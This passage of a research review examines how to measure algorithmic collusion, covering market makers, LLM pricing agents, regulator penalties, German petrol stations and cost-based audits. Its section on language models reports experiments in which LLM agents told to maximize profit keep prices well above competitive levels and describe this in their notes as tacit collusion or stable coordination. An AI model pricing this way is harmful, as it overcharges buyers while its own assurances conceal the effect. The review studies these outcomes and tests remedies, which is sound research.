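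*Cooperation between Independent Market Makers* (Han, 2022) also includes inventory risk and finds that high spreads can be the most likely choice for Q-learning programs even when the lowest spread is the only Nash equilibrium. Some work on market makers, including *Can maker-taker fees prevent algorithmic cooperation in market making?* (2022), uses the strategy-based definition instead. Under that definition, Cont and Xiong's market makers would probably not be colluding, because their quotes depend only on their own inventory and they have no direct record of a rival's price cut.

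### Judging market makers by how they interact

Wang, Ventre and Polukarov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making*, look for collusion without calculating a competitive spread. They measure how similarly two programs behave: how often their quotes are nearly the same, how far apart the quotes are, how often both trade on the same side in the same period, and how much their inventories differ.

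Wang and colleagues' main test pairs program A, trained alone under changing market conditions, with program B1, trained to maximize its own profit in competition with A. The two programs' quotes were never close enough to count as herding, and B1 made 63% of the trades. Wang and colleagues conclude there is "no evidence of collusion". They suggest that the programs could not collude because a random process outside the programs' control determined the market price.

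That explanation is doubtful. The market price in Cont and Xiong's model is also a random process that the market makers cannot influence, yet spreads ended above the Nash level. Market makers can overcharge their clients without moving the market price by widening their quotes around it.

The similarity measures can also point in the wrong direction:

| | A and B1 | Two copies of B1 |
|---|---|---|
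| Share of periods with nearly equal quotes | 0% | 47% |
| Average distance between the two bids | 0.189 | 0.012 |
| Average distance between the two asks | 0.558 | 0.056 |
| Average spread | 4.62 | 4.24 |

The two copies of B1 look far more coordinated than A and B1 do, but they offer clients a narrower spread. The copies' quotes are similar because they run the same program. When A and B1 are in the market together, each quotes almost exactly what it quotes as the only market maker, so having a rival does not make either more competitive.

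A third program, B2, provides a rough check on whether these spreads were competitive. Wang and colleagues trained it to reduce its opponent's profit, and it quoted much closer to the market price. Against B1, it earned 234 on average, while the two copies of B1 earned 219 and 223. Undercutting B1 may therefore have been profitable, although the difference is small compared with the variation between runs. Measures of interaction can help explain how two programs keep a spread wide, but judging whether it is too wide still requires a benchmark.

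### Volatility widens every competitive spread

Similar movements are even weaker evidence when all market makers face the same risk. Onger and Foscari (2026), in *Equilibria and Learning in Competitive Market Making*, derive the Nash spread for two or more market makers facing a trader who knows the asset's value and always trades. The trader buys if the value is above the midpoint between the best bid and the best ask, and sells if it is below. In equilibrium, market makers earn zero profit on each side:

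ask = average value when it is above the midpoint

bid = average value when it is below the midpoint

The midpoint must also lie halfway between these two quotes. If the value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.40 and 0.60, the midpoint is 0.50, the ask is 0.55 and the bid is 0.45. If the range doubles to between 0.30 and 0.70, the ask becomes 0.60 and the bid 0.40, so the competitive spread also doubles.

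Onger and Foscari prove that this proportionality holds for any family of distributions that differ only in their center and scale, such as the normal distributions, apart from a technical restriction to a bounded range. If σ is the standard deviation of the asset's value, then

spread = σ × a constant that depends on the shape of the distribution

The constant is about 1.73 for the uniform distribution in the example and about 1.60 for a normal distribution. When volatility rises, every market maker widens its spread by the same proportion, without communicating or reacting to the others. A test that treats simultaneous widening as a sign of collusion would therefore flag competitive market makers on every turbulent day. Onger and Foscari conclude that such tests should control for volatility and note that volatility must be estimated.

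In the simulations of Colliard and colleagues, the programs' profit per trade rose with volatility even when clients had no information and the zero-profit spread was always zero. A statistical control that removed every change in the spread associated with volatility would therefore remove part of this excess profit too. It is safer to calculate the competitive spread at each level of volatility and compare the actual spread with it.

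A fall in volatility may be more informative. The competitive spread then narrows by as much as it widened when volatility rose. But when Colliard and colleagues changed the volatility after training the programs, the programs raised their prices quickly after an increase and left them unchanged after a decrease. Higher volatility reduces the profit at the current price until another price looks better. Lower volatility raises that profit, so a program that no longer experiments keeps its current price. Spreads that widen in a crisis and stay wide afterwards are therefore a warning sign, although this mechanism involves no collusion in the strategy-based sense.

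Onger and Foscari also show that programs can learn the benchmark. When two market makers use programs with vanishing swap regret, average market prices come close to the range of Nash prices, provided the tick is small and the distribution of values meets a certain condition. In one set of simulations with a tick of 0.1, the learned spread followed the theoretical one as volatility rose but was always somewhat wider. With a normal distribution and a σ of 0.1, the theoretical spread is only 0.16, so the coarse tick may account for the excess.

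The profit gain is of little use in this model. Because the trader always trades, a monopolist would quote the widest spread allowed. The upper end of the scale would then depend on the permitted range of quotes rather than on demand.

### A price path without trading impact

A market can be overpriced even when its market makers earn nothing from the spread. *The Invisible Handshake* (Foscari, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2025) describes a market with one market maker, who represents all liquidity providers, and one taker, who represents everyone placing orders. The taker's purchases push the price up and its sales push it down. The market maker decides how strongly the price responds. Random shocks, which represent news about the asset, then multiply the price.

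The benchmark is the path the price would have taken with the same shocks but no impact from trades. Mispricing at time t is

M_t = log(market price) − log(price without trading impact)

Foscari and colleagues call mispricing persistent if, with probability 1, the absolute value of M_t grows without limit. If M_t itself grows without limit, the asset is persistently overpriced. This condition is much stricter than the persistence that the outcome-based definition of collusion requires. An asset that always cost 20% too much would not meet it, but one whose overpricing grew by a hundredth of a percent per trade would.

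The average change in M_t per trade, called the drift, is

φ × log(1 + u) + (1 − φ) × log(1 − d)

where φ is the probability that the taker buys, u is the proportion by which a purchase raises the price, and d is the proportion by which a sale lowers it. Suppose purchases and sales are equally likely. If a purchase raises the price by 10% and a sale lowers it by 5%, the drift is about +2.2% per trade, and after 100 trades the price is typically about nine times the benchmark. If both impacts are 10%, the drift is about −0.5%, because a rise of 10% followed by a fall of 10% leaves the price 1% lower.

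The market maker's expected profit from each trade is zero because the taker pays a price that includes the impact of its own order, which is also the expected price in the next period. Both sides still gain when the price rises because they already own the asset. Suppose each holds 100 shares at a price of 10, and the taker buys one more from the market maker at 11. The market maker now has 99 shares worth 1,089 and 11 in cash, while the taker has 101 shares worth 1,111 and has paid 11. Each position is worth 1,100, so both are 100 richer on paper, although neither has profited at the other's expense. A test based on the market maker's trading profit would therefore miss the overpricing, which is not a cartel margin.

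A benchmark based on Nash equilibrium would also miss this overpricing. In each round, each side's expected gain is the expected price change times the number of shares it holds, so both sides do best by pushing the price up. Foscari and colleagues prove that a common learning method, in which each side gradually adjusts its strategy in the direction that raises its own wealth, reaches in finite time strategies that cause overpricing, under conditions on the noise and step size. Neither side has to threaten the other. The incentive disappears when the total number of shares is zero, as in prediction markets, where one trader's gain on a contract is always another's loss.

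The model leaves out traders who could profit from correcting the price. It excludes short selling, in which a trader sells borrowed shares and gains if the price falls, on the grounds that such positions cancel out across the market. But short sellers can still affect the price. Foscari and colleagues say they do not expect real prices to rise without limit, and that they deliberately left out forces that would counteract the drift.

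The benchmark switches off the impact of trading, so it also assumes that orders carry no information. In the market of Colliard and colleagues, a purchase is evidence that the asset is worth 4. If a second client arrives before the asset's value is known, competitive market makers raise their ask if the first client bought and lower it if she did not. Comparing their quotes with a price path that ignored trades would count this correct response as mispricing.

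### When the traders know more than the market makers

Researchers also look for collusion among traders who deal with market makers and do not set prices for buyers. *Deviations from the Nash equilibrium in a two-player optimal execution game* (2024) studies two learning programs that each have to sell a large position. It measures the cost of selling, including how much their orders lower the price, and defines collusion by low costs for both sellers, with the Nash equilibrium as the competitive benchmark. It proves that any collusive strategy in this sense is a Pareto optimum for the two sellers.

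For informed traders, the benchmark consists of their trading profit and how much their orders reveal about the asset's value. In the standard model, Kyle (1985), informed traders know this value and place orders alongside uninformed traders, whose orders are random. Market makers see only the total of all orders and set a price at which they break even on average. An informed trader who places a larger order reveals more of what it knows and so gets a worse price.

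If two informed traders compete in a single round, each trades more than would maximize their combined profit, because part of the loss from moving the price falls on the other. The price then reveals two-thirds of the variance in the asset's value. If they act as one trader, it reveals only half, and their combined profit, which comes from the uninformed traders, rises by about 6%. The price is not too high on average in either case, so a test for supra-competitive prices would not detect the coordination.

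Collusion among the informed traders also changes the benchmark for the market makers. When the informed traders trade less, each unit of the total order is a stronger signal, so competitive market makers move the price about 6% more per unit. Trading becomes more expensive even though the market makers still earn nothing.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji, in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, replace the informed traders in Kyle's model with Q-learning programs. According to Colliard and colleagues' summary of the 2023 version, the programs compete less in noisier markets, where they place smaller orders and earn higher average profits. Colliard and colleagues relate this to a failure to learn, like that of their own market makers, which Dou and co-authors call "artificial stupidity". But they also cite the same work as an example of collusion sustained by punishment.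 Less informative prices and higher profits can therefore show that informed traders are competing less than in the Nash equilibrium, but not whether the cause is threats or poor learning.

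## What does the measure show for pricing agents built on language models?

A Q-learning program has to learn about a market by trying many prices. A firm can instead give written instructions to a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, and let it set the price. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) replaces the Q-learning programs in Calvano and colleagues' two-seller market with language models. It keeps the same benchmarks, a static Nash price of 1.473 and a monopoly price of 1.925. The ACM Conference on Economics and Computation accepted the paper in 2026.

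### Two sellers and a paragraph of instructions

In each of 300 periods, each model receives a text that gives the unit cost, a price ceiling, both sellers' prices over the last 100 periods, its own sales and profits, and the notes it wrote one period earlier. The model then writes new notes and sets a price. The text does not include the demand formula, and the model can communicate with its rival only through prices. For the main experiment, Fish and colleagues chose OpenAI's GPT-4, the only one of five models that found the most profitable price when it had no rival.

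Fish and colleagues instructed every model to maximize long-run profit, but used two versions of the instructions. The "profit wording" added that the model should not do anything to undermine profitability. The "undercutting wording" added that a seller who charges less than its competitor usually sells more. In 21 runs with each wording, average prices and profits over the last 50 periods were above the benchmark. The profit wording led to much higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price, and to profits close to the monopoly level. Missing knowledge does not explain the difference, because models given the profit wording answered yes in all 20 trials when asked whether a lower price than the competitor's usually sells more.

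The averages that Fish and colleagues report for three sets of runs give the following scores, with profits on the scale of the earlier sections:

| Model and instructions | Average price | Average profit | Price index | Profit gain Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, undercutting wording | 1.689 | 0.286 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4, undercutting wording plus a preference for early profit | 1.685 | 0.283 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
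| GPT-5.2, profit wording | 1.79 | 0.272 | 0.70 | 0.43 |

The last row comes from a February 2026 repeat with a much newer model. Two sellers who both charged a steady 1.79 would have a Δ of 0.89, so a Δ of 0.43 means prices varied widely between runs or between sellers. The median profit was 0.292, which gives a Δ of 0.60.

In theory, sellers who prefer early profit should find it harder to collude, yet the instruction to prefer early profit hardly changed prices. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, did find that patience raised prices when they varied the period over which the model should maximize profit. Two patient sellers running DeepSeek-R1 charged about 22% more than the static Nash price, a mixed pair charged about 10% more, and two short-sighted sellers charged roughly the Nash price. The short-sighted pairs serve as a control, like the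 impatient Q-learning programs of Calvano and colleagues, because they show that the model can find the competitive price.

Keppo and colleagues also found that the increase fell to 7% when one seller had less access to market data than the other. The increase was 36% with three patient sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. These percentages are hard to compare across markets of different sizes. In the example market, the monopoly price is 31% above the static Nash price with two sellers and 46% above it with three, so a larger percentage does not necessarily mean that prices are closer to the monopoly price.

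The form of the task can matter as much as the wording of the instructions. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied sellers of identical products. Models that saw the rival's past prices and set a price every period could keep prices high against a copy of themselves. Models that saw a summary of their own profits, and only occasionally chose probabilities for a list of prices, moved towards the competitive price. A value of Δ therefore depends on the model's instructions, the data it sees and the form of its answer, as well as on the model itself.

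### Four models in one market

Lee tested whether high prices persist when competing firms buy their models from different companies. Each market had four sellers, a static Nash price of 1.33 and a monopoly price of 2.05. The models were the cheapest versions of Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and DeepSeek, each set to the least reasoning its provider allowed. The instructions shortened the profit wording, and each model received data from the last 20 periods.

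There were eleven mixes. In four of them, one model ran all four sellers. In six, two models ran two sellers each, and in the last, each model ran one seller. Lee ran every mix 20 times for 200 periods. The markets with a single model ended as follows:

| Model running all four sellers | Average price | Profit gain Δ | Buyers' index | Runs that settled (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 19 |
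| Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 | −0.19 | 19 |
| DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | 0.76 | 14 |
| GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 | −0.11 | 0 |

The buyers' index is 1 if buyers gain as much as they would at the static Nash price and 0 if they gain only as much as they would at the monopoly price. It is negative for Gemini and GPT, whose prices often went above the monopoly price. The DeepSeek average combines two different outcomes. Half of the runs ended near the Nash price after a series of one-cent cuts, and the other half settled at prices between 1.6 and 2.2.

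Keppo and colleagues call an outcome collusive if prices are above the static Nash price and have stabilized. The GPT markets are not collusive by that test because their prices never stopped drifting. The four Gemini runs that froze at 3.00 would pass, but no cartel would choose that price, because the sellers earned less there than under competition. The sellers in those runs described their situation as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

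The Claude markets settled within 10 to 15 periods, compared with an average of 850,000 for the Q-learning programs. A firm that repriced daily would see the high price within weeks. This weakens den Boer and colleagues' objection that high profits arrive too late to matter to the firm. With a discount factor of 0.95, profits after period 15 still make up 46% of the total weight.

### Who gains in a mixed market?

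Mixing models did not lower prices in general. The average Δ was 0.31 across all mixed markets and 0.40 across all single-model markets, a difference that chance could explain. The results for individual mixes varied much more. The next table gives the Δ of each model's sellers, with their average price in brackets:

| Mix | Whole market | DeepSeek | Claude | Gemini | GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
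| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | | 0.95 (2.07) | 0.88 (2.09) | |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.87 (1.79) | | 0.59 (1.85) | |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | | | 0.52 (2.05) | 0.17 (2.07) |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.39 (1.53) | 0.27 (1.59) | | |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | | 0.25 (1.50) | | −0.32 (1.60) |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 0.26 (1.47) | | | −0.48 (1.63) |
| One seller of each | 0.02 | 0.12 (1.42) | 0.16 (1.41) | 0.09 (1.45) | −0.29 (1.36) |

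In the two-model markets, DeepSeek always earned more than the other model. Claude earned more than Gemini, and all three earned more than GPT. The order was the same in the market with one seller of each model, except that Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek.

Gemini keeps the market's price up but gains less from it than its partners do, unless the partner is GPT. It started every run at 3.00, while Claude always started at 2.50. Both cut their prices during the first 30 periods and then barely changed them, so a market with Gemini tended to settle at a higher level. When DeepSeek shared the market with Gemini, it charged six cents less and earned about 0.186 per period against Gemini's 0.152. DeepSeek's Δ was 0.87, far above the 0.24 it reached in a market with only DeepSeek agents. Lee compares this to price leadership among human firms, where one firm holds a high price and others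 sell slightly below it. The evidence for any single pair is limited, because no pair's effect on the overall Δ remains significant after correcting for the seven mixes tested.

An average over such unequal sellers can mislead in both directions. Suppose three sellers charge the monopoly price of 2.05 and the fourth charges 1.50. The fourth earns 0.342, while the other three earn 0.079 each, slightly less than the 0.0815 they would earn under competition. The market's Δ is still 0.53, all of it due to the seller that undercuts the others.

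The opposite error occurs in the markets that GPT shared with DeepSeek. The DeepSeek sellers earned 38% more than under competition, but the GPT sellers earned less than a third of the competitive profit. This pulled the average down and produced a Δ of −0.11, which wrongly suggests that nobody benefited from high prices. Researchers who report Δ for a mixed market should therefore also report it for each seller.

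### A penalty that starts from the benchmark

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, a study from September 2026, tested three remedies on DeepSeek-V3.1 in the two-seller market, using the two wordings of Fish and colleagues and seven runs for each condition. The first remedy was a sentence warning that an antitrust regulator was monitoring the market. The second was a penalty on prices above the benchmark of 1.473, and the third was an additional seller that drew its price at random from a narrow range around that benchmark.

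| Remedy | Average price, profit wording | Price index | Average price, undercutting wording | Price index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.730 | 0.57 | 1.398 | −0.17 |
| Warning | 1.582 | 0.24 | 1.453 | −0.04 |
| Penalty | 1.508 | 0.08 | 1.432 | −0.09 |
| Third seller | 1.325 | −0.37 | 1.290 | −0.57 |

The warning lowered prices under the profit wording, but six of the seven runs stayed above the benchmark. According to Lee's summary, *Institutional AI* (2026) found that in markets where firms choose quantities, a written prohibition did not reduce collusion, but outside enforcement did.

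The simulated regulator calculates the penalty in three steps:

1. It takes the price index of the two sellers' average price and averages it over the last 25 periods.
2. It sets a probability of detection, which is 0.02 plus 0.8 times the amount by which that average exceeds 0.2. A price increase since the last period raises the probability further.
3. It multiplies this probability by each seller's accumulated overcharge. Every period adds 15% of the new overcharge, which is the gap between the seller's price and 1.473 times the units sold, and 10% of the old total expires.

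If both sellers hold a price of 1.70, the penalty takes about 13% of each seller's profit. The models receive their reduced profit but not the rule. The penalty leaves some reward for high prices, because the sellers' joint profit after the penalty would still be highest at a common price of about 1.65. In the simulations, prices ended well below that.

#### If the benchmark is wrong

The rule treats the static Nash price as known, but a real regulator would have to estimate it. Suppose each unit costs 1.20 and the regulator believes it costs 1. The true static Nash price is then 1.65, and two sellers who compete as hard as is profitable would each lose about 10% of their profit to the penalty. A cost increase would look like collusion, and the resulting price rise would also increase the probability of detection.

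The benchmark can also be too high. With the randomly priced third seller in the market, the static Nash price for the two language models falls to 1.389, and the price that maximizes their joint profit falls to 1.5625. If the regulator kept the old benchmark, the two models could charge 1.473 without any penalty, which is almost halfway from the new Nash price to the new joint maximum. The part of the penalty for lasting high prices would begin only at 1.563, about the price a cartel of the two would choose. The study recalculated the benchmark before scoring this remedy, and a regulator would have to do the same every time a seller entered or left the market.

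Even with a correct benchmark, the penalty may not fall on the seller that profits. If one seller keeps its price at 1.90 while the other charges 1.50, the first earns less than under competition and also loses 19% of its profit to the penalty, while the second earns far more and loses only 2%.

### Do the stated reasons settle the dispute over definitions?

Language models and Q-learning programs start with different information. Keppo and colleagues note that language models' training texts include textbook accounts of competition among a few firms. Fish and colleagues add that the models may also have learned from antitrust cases and research on algorithmic collusion, so more writing about the problem could make it worse. In Lee's experiment, Gemini and Claude started with prices of 3.00 and 2.50, far above both benchmarks, which suggests that they had not learned the right price beforehand.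 General ideas about price wars could still have guided their later prices.

The models also write notes giving their reasons, and researchers can test whether these notes affect prices. Fish and colleagues restarted their runs at an early period, replaced one seller's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and had it choose its price again. Over 3,024 trials, the new price was 0.039 higher on average. Sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered it by 0.038. Both tests erased the rest of the notes, so the erasure alone cannot explain the opposite effects. The content of a model's notes therefore affects its next price.

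A seller that keeps its price up for fear of a price war meets the strategy-based definition of collusion only if its rival would respond to a price cut. If the fear is unfounded, the seller resembles those in Cho and Williams, which overestimate how closely their rival follows them.

To test whether sellers actually respond to each other, Fish and colleagues estimated how a seller's price depends on both sellers' prices one period earlier. With the profit wording, a seller lowered its price by about 1 cent after its rival cut by 10 cents, and about half of this response carried over to each following period. Fish and colleagues consider this consistent with a reward-punishment scheme. The direction fits, but the response is too weak to deter a price cut. If both sellers charge 1.80 and one drops to 1.70 for a single period, it gains 0.028 in that period and loses about 0.011 over all later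 periods. These estimates do not rule out punishment, because larger cuts might provoke a stronger response and sellers seldom have to carry out a threat that works.

Lee's data raise similar doubts. After period 30, when a rival newly undercut a Gemini seller, that seller lowered its price in the next period only 22% of the time. Claude sellers did so only 18% of the time. Yet if all four sellers charge the monopoly price, a seller that cuts its price by 10 cents earns nearly 25% more until the others react.

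The mitigation study shows that responding to a rival's price is not a reliable sign of collusion either. Without a remedy, sellers responded more strongly to each other under the undercutting wording, where average prices were below the benchmark, than under the profit wording. When the penalty had brought prices close to the static Nash price, the models still wrote of maintaining "stable coordination" around 1.47.

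The words the models used in Lee's experiment are also a poor guide to their prices. DeepSeek used words such as "collude" or "collusion" in 34% of its notes, more than any other model, but its markets had much lower prices than those of Claude and Gemini. It described the price it settled on as tacit collusion whether that price was high or close to the Nash level. GPT almost never used such words, and its markets had the highest prices. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a merchant to collude with other sellers, it said no, but such assurances are equally weak evidence.

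Keppo and colleagues conclude that outcomes are the only feasible test for now, because nobody can fully trace how a language model arrives at its price. In simulations, however, researchers can also test the strategy-based definition, which depends on what sellers do after a price cut. They can observe this without understanding the model's reasoning, by restarting a run and applying the forced price cut that Calvano and colleagues used on Q-learning programs. They would have to repeat every forced cut many times, because a language model may answer the same text differently each time.

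## Can collusion be tested when costs and demand are unknown?

In a simulation, researchers choose the costs and the demand formula, so they can calculate the static Nash and monopoly prices exactly. In a real market, they often see little more than the prices. Firms keep their costs secret, and even a firm with perfect records does not know how much it would have sold at a price it never charged. To apply the profit gain to a real market, researchers therefore have to estimate both the static Nash and monopoly profits, and a modest error can change whether the firms appear to be colluding.

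Suppose an outsider sees both sellers in the example market charging 1.60. At least three different markets could produce that price:

| Possible market | Unit cost | Measure of product differences | Static Nash price | Price index of 1.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.473 | 0.28 |
| Higher costs | 1.14 | 0.25 | 1.60 | 0 |
| Products that differ more | 1.00 | 0.34 | 1.60 | 0 |

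Sales data help economists estimate demand, because they show how buyers respond when prices change. Costs are harder to estimate, and economists often infer them by assuming that sellers compete and working backwards from the price. With the original demand formula and a price of 1.60, this method gives a cost of 1.14. But the assumption guarantees a profit gain of zero, so a cost inferred this way cannot be used to test whether the sellers compete.

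Field researchers have mostly avoided the problem by comparing prices or margins before and after sellers adopt pricing software, or between adopters and other sellers. Computer scientists have proposed an audit that tests whether any plausible cost would make a seller's prices competitive.

### Petrol stations in Germany

The best-known field study is *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024). German petrol stations have to disclose their prices, and pricing software that learns from data became widely available to them in 2017. The researchers examined whether a station's margin, the gap between its price and the cost of its fuel, rose after it adopted such software.

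The researchers first had to work out which stations had adopted pricing software, since this was not public. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), a summary by two of the researchers, describes four markers of the software: how often a station changes its price each day, how fast it responds to rivals' price changes, how strongly it responds to crude oil prices, and how strongly it responds to local weather. For each marker, a statistical test picked the week in which the station's behavior changed most sharply. The researchers counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these breaks fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this condition, and most of the breaks occurred in the summer of 2017, which fits the arrival of the software.

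Adopters may also differ from other stations in ways that affect margins. For example, a station with a good manager might be more likely to buy the software and might have earned more even without it. The researchers therefore predicted adoption from the behavior of the station's brand. A brand's headquarters can subsidize new technology or train staff to use it, and its decision should not depend on the manager of one station. Headquarters did not announce their decisions either, so the researchers instead used the share of the brand's stations that had adopted. This method gives a misleading answer if a brand changed something else that affects margins at the same time, such as its pricing policy.

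The published results depend strongly on local competition:

| Stations compared | Effect on margins |
|---|---|
| All adopters | About 15% higher |
| Adopters with no local competitor | No increase |
| Markets with two or three stations, only some of which adopt | No increase |
| Markets with two or three stations, all of which adopt | Almost 40% higher than where none adopt |

The local monopolists are the most useful comparison. If the software only predicted demand better or followed wholesale prices more closely, it should have raised their margins too. Their margins did not rise, so the software probably affected margins by changing how stations compete.

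The difference between partial and full adoption is also evidence against one non-collusive explanation, that some sellers change prices faster than others. In Brown and MacKay's model, a difference in speed raises prices only while one seller is faster than the other, but the petrol stations showed the opposite pattern. The results are compatible with Brown and MacKay's other case, in which both sellers commit to pricing rules that respond to each other.

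#### Had the stations learned to collude?

After all the stations in a market had adopted algorithmic pricing, a station became more likely to answer a rival's price cut with an immediate cut of its own, but its response to price increases did not change. Clark and Ershov compare this to a punishment strategy or a policy of matching rivals' prices. The finding is weaker evidence than the forced price cuts in simulations because the stations' cuts were not random. Two stations may lower their prices within minutes of each other because both have noticed the same drop in demand. Fast responses to rivals were also one of the markers used to identify adopters, so some increase in speed was to be expected, though this does not explain why only the response to cuts changed.

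The timing of the increase is another clue that the programs learned to collude. *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, a 2021 review by the petrol researchers and others (which shares its main title with Klein's paper), cites an earlier version of the petrol study. It reports that margins began to rise only about a year after all stations in a market had adopted pricing programs. The review argues that margins would have risen at once if the programs were simply unable to compete, because only learning to collude takes time.

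That inference is doubtful. A learning mistake can also take time to develop, as in the model of Cho and Williams, where prices start to climb only after a run of coincidences. A year is also very short compared with the Q-learning experiments. The programs of Calvano and colleagues needed 850,000 periods, which would take more than 230 years at ten price changes a day. The commercial programs start with training on past data and may use different methods, so the time they took to learn is weak evidence of what they learned.

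The study also does not estimate the static Nash price. It shows that margins were almost 40% higher than in markets where people or older software set the prices, but not whether margins were competitive to begin with. If some stations had been in a price war, part of the increase could be a return to normal. Clark and Ershov point out that the increase is about as large as in earlier studies of coordination among petrol stations, which makes collusion more believable. But they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behavior by the brands or software companies, and they could not determine whether stations in the same market used the same program.

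The evidence that widespread adoption softened competition is therefore fairly strong. The evidence that the programs threatened each other is much weaker.

### Sellers on an online marketplace

Pricing software first made prices fall on online marketplaces. In *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, Musolff studies sellers who start using repricing tools, which automatically change a seller's price when rivals change theirs. The sellers cut their own prices by 16.93% on average, and market prices fell by 9.67%.

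A common pricing rule is to charge slightly less than the cheapest rival. If two sellers both follow it, they keep pushing prices down. Software companies therefore developed "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise the price in the hope that rivals will follow. A rival's undercutting program raises its price too, because the price it has to undercut is now higher. When a seller adopted such a strategy in a market with fewer than six serious competitors, competitors' prices and market prices eventually rose by 11.4%.

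These cycles can earn sellers most of the monopoly profit. Suppose two sellers have no costs, the cheaper one gets all the buyers, and total sales are 20 minus the lower price. A monopoly would charge 10. The sellers take turns undercutting each other by 1, but one of them jumps to 16 whenever it would otherwise have to charge 4. The price buyers pay falls from 15 to 5, then jumps back up. The average price is 9.6, and the sellers together earn 89% of the monopoly profit. Musolff's own model, in which sellers choose among the rules that repricing tools offer, suggests that the average price over a cycle will be the monopoly price.

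The size of the harm depends on which price is used as the baseline. If a market's price first fell by 9.67% and then rose by 11.4%, it would end up less than 1% above where it began. There would seem to be no harm compared with the price before any automation, but a substantial increase compared with the price after the initial fall. This is only an illustration, because the two estimates come from different groups of products. Neither baseline is the static Nash price, which is close to cost for identical products.

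Musolff's evidence shows more clearly than the petrol study how prices rise, because the resetting strategies are known and their purpose is explicit. It is not evidence that programs learn to collude, because people designed these strategies to raise prices. The fuller outcome-based definition from Abada and colleagues therefore excludes them, as it does the poster cartel. Whether they meet the strategy-based definition is disputable, as it is for Brown and MacKay's linear rules, because an undercutting program lowers its price when a rival does and raises it when the rival does. Musolff also found that price cycles were still relatively rare, even among products with at least one seller using a repricing tool, but could become much more common.

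### Which costs would excuse the price?

A regulator investigating a single seller may have no earlier period or similar market for comparison. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose an audit that needs neither. It uses the seller's price and sales data to find which costs would make those prices sensible. The seller passes if one of those costs is plausible.

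Suppose a seller sells 10 units a day at a price of 6 and would have sold 15 at a price of 5. If each unit costs c, it earns 10 × (6 − c) and could have earned 15 × (5 − c). Its regret is the difference:

(75 − 15c) − (60 − 10c) = 15 − 5c

If the seller's cost is 1, it gave up 10 a day in profit by not charging 5. If its cost is 3, both prices are equally profitable, and if its cost is above 3, the higher price is more profitable. Its behavior is therefore consistent with competition only if its cost is at least 3.

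A higher price provides an upper limit. If the seller would have sold 6 units at a price of 7, that price would have been more profitable than 6 at any cost above 4.5. The regret at each cost is then as follows:

| Unit cost | Profit at a price of 5 | Profit at a price of 6 | Profit at a price of 7 | Regret from charging 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 50 | 36 | 10 |
| 2 | 45 | 40 | 30 | 5 |
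| 3 | 30 | 30 | 24 | 0 |
| 4 | 15 | 20 | 18 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 12 | 2 |
| 6 | −15 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

An auditor who believes the cost is between 2 and 4 has to pass the seller, but one who is sure the cost is between 1 and 2 can fail the seller, because even the most favorable cost in that range leaves a regret of 5. Hartline and colleagues call a seller "plausibly non-collusive" if its regret shrinks to zero over time for at least one cost in the plausible range.

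#### Estimating sales at other prices

The example assumes that the auditor knows how much the seller would have sold at 5 and at 7. In practice, the seller's program has to provide this information by sometimes charging those prices at random and recording the probability of each price.

Suppose the program charges 5 with a probability of 10%. On a day when it charges 5 and sells 15 units, the auditor divides 15 by 0.10 and records 150. On all other days the auditor records zero for that price. Over many days the average is about 15, the number the seller would have sold by always charging 5. Dividing by the probability matters when the probability varies from day to day. If the program is more likely to charge 5 on quiet days, a simple average of sales at 5 would be too low. The division corrects this by giving more weight to sales on busy days, when the program was less likely to charge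 5.

Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, describe the complete audit in four steps:

1. For every round, the auditor estimates how much the seller would have sold at each price.
2. For a given cost, the auditor takes each price the seller used and finds the single replacement that would have raised profit most. The sum of these gains, averaged over all rounds, is the seller's regret.
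3. The auditor repeats this for every cost in the plausible range and keeps the lowest regret.
4. The auditor adds a margin for estimation error. The seller passes if the total is no more than twice a target level r.

The regret in step 2 is swap regret, which Hartline and colleagues call calibrated regret. In symbols, it is

R(c) = Σ over p of { max over q of (1/T) Σ π_t(p) × [(q − c) × x_t(q) − (p − c) × x_t(p)] }

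where the inner sum runs over the T rounds, π_t(p) is the probability that the seller charges p in round t, and x_t(q) is what it would sell at price q. For any pair of prices, the gain from switching changes in a straight line as the cost changes, like 15 − 5c in the example. A computer can therefore find the most favorable cost quickly.

#### Prices the seller never charges

The 2024 audit requires the program to have some chance of choosing each permitted price in every round. This excludes a shop that charges 2.99 but never 3.00, even if its prices are competitive. The 2025 version removes the requirement by using pessimistic calibrated regret, the highest regret consistent with the data.

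If the seller had no chance of charging a price, the auditor uses the estimated sales at the nearest lower price the seller had some chance of charging. This is the worst case for the seller, because sales do not rise when the price goes up. The shop that never charges 3.00 then appears to give up at most one cent per unit. If there is no such lower price, the auditor assumes the highest possible sales.

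The rule allows only small gaps. If the seller in the example never charged 7, the auditor would have to assume that it could have sold 10 units at that price rather than 6 units. The seller's regret from charging 6 would then be at least 10 at every cost, and it would fail the audit even if its prices were perfectly competitive. Hartline and colleagues accept this because they think a seller should have to provide enough information to show that it competes. They also prove that any audit that reliably detects high regret must be at least this strict.

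### How much data does the audit need?

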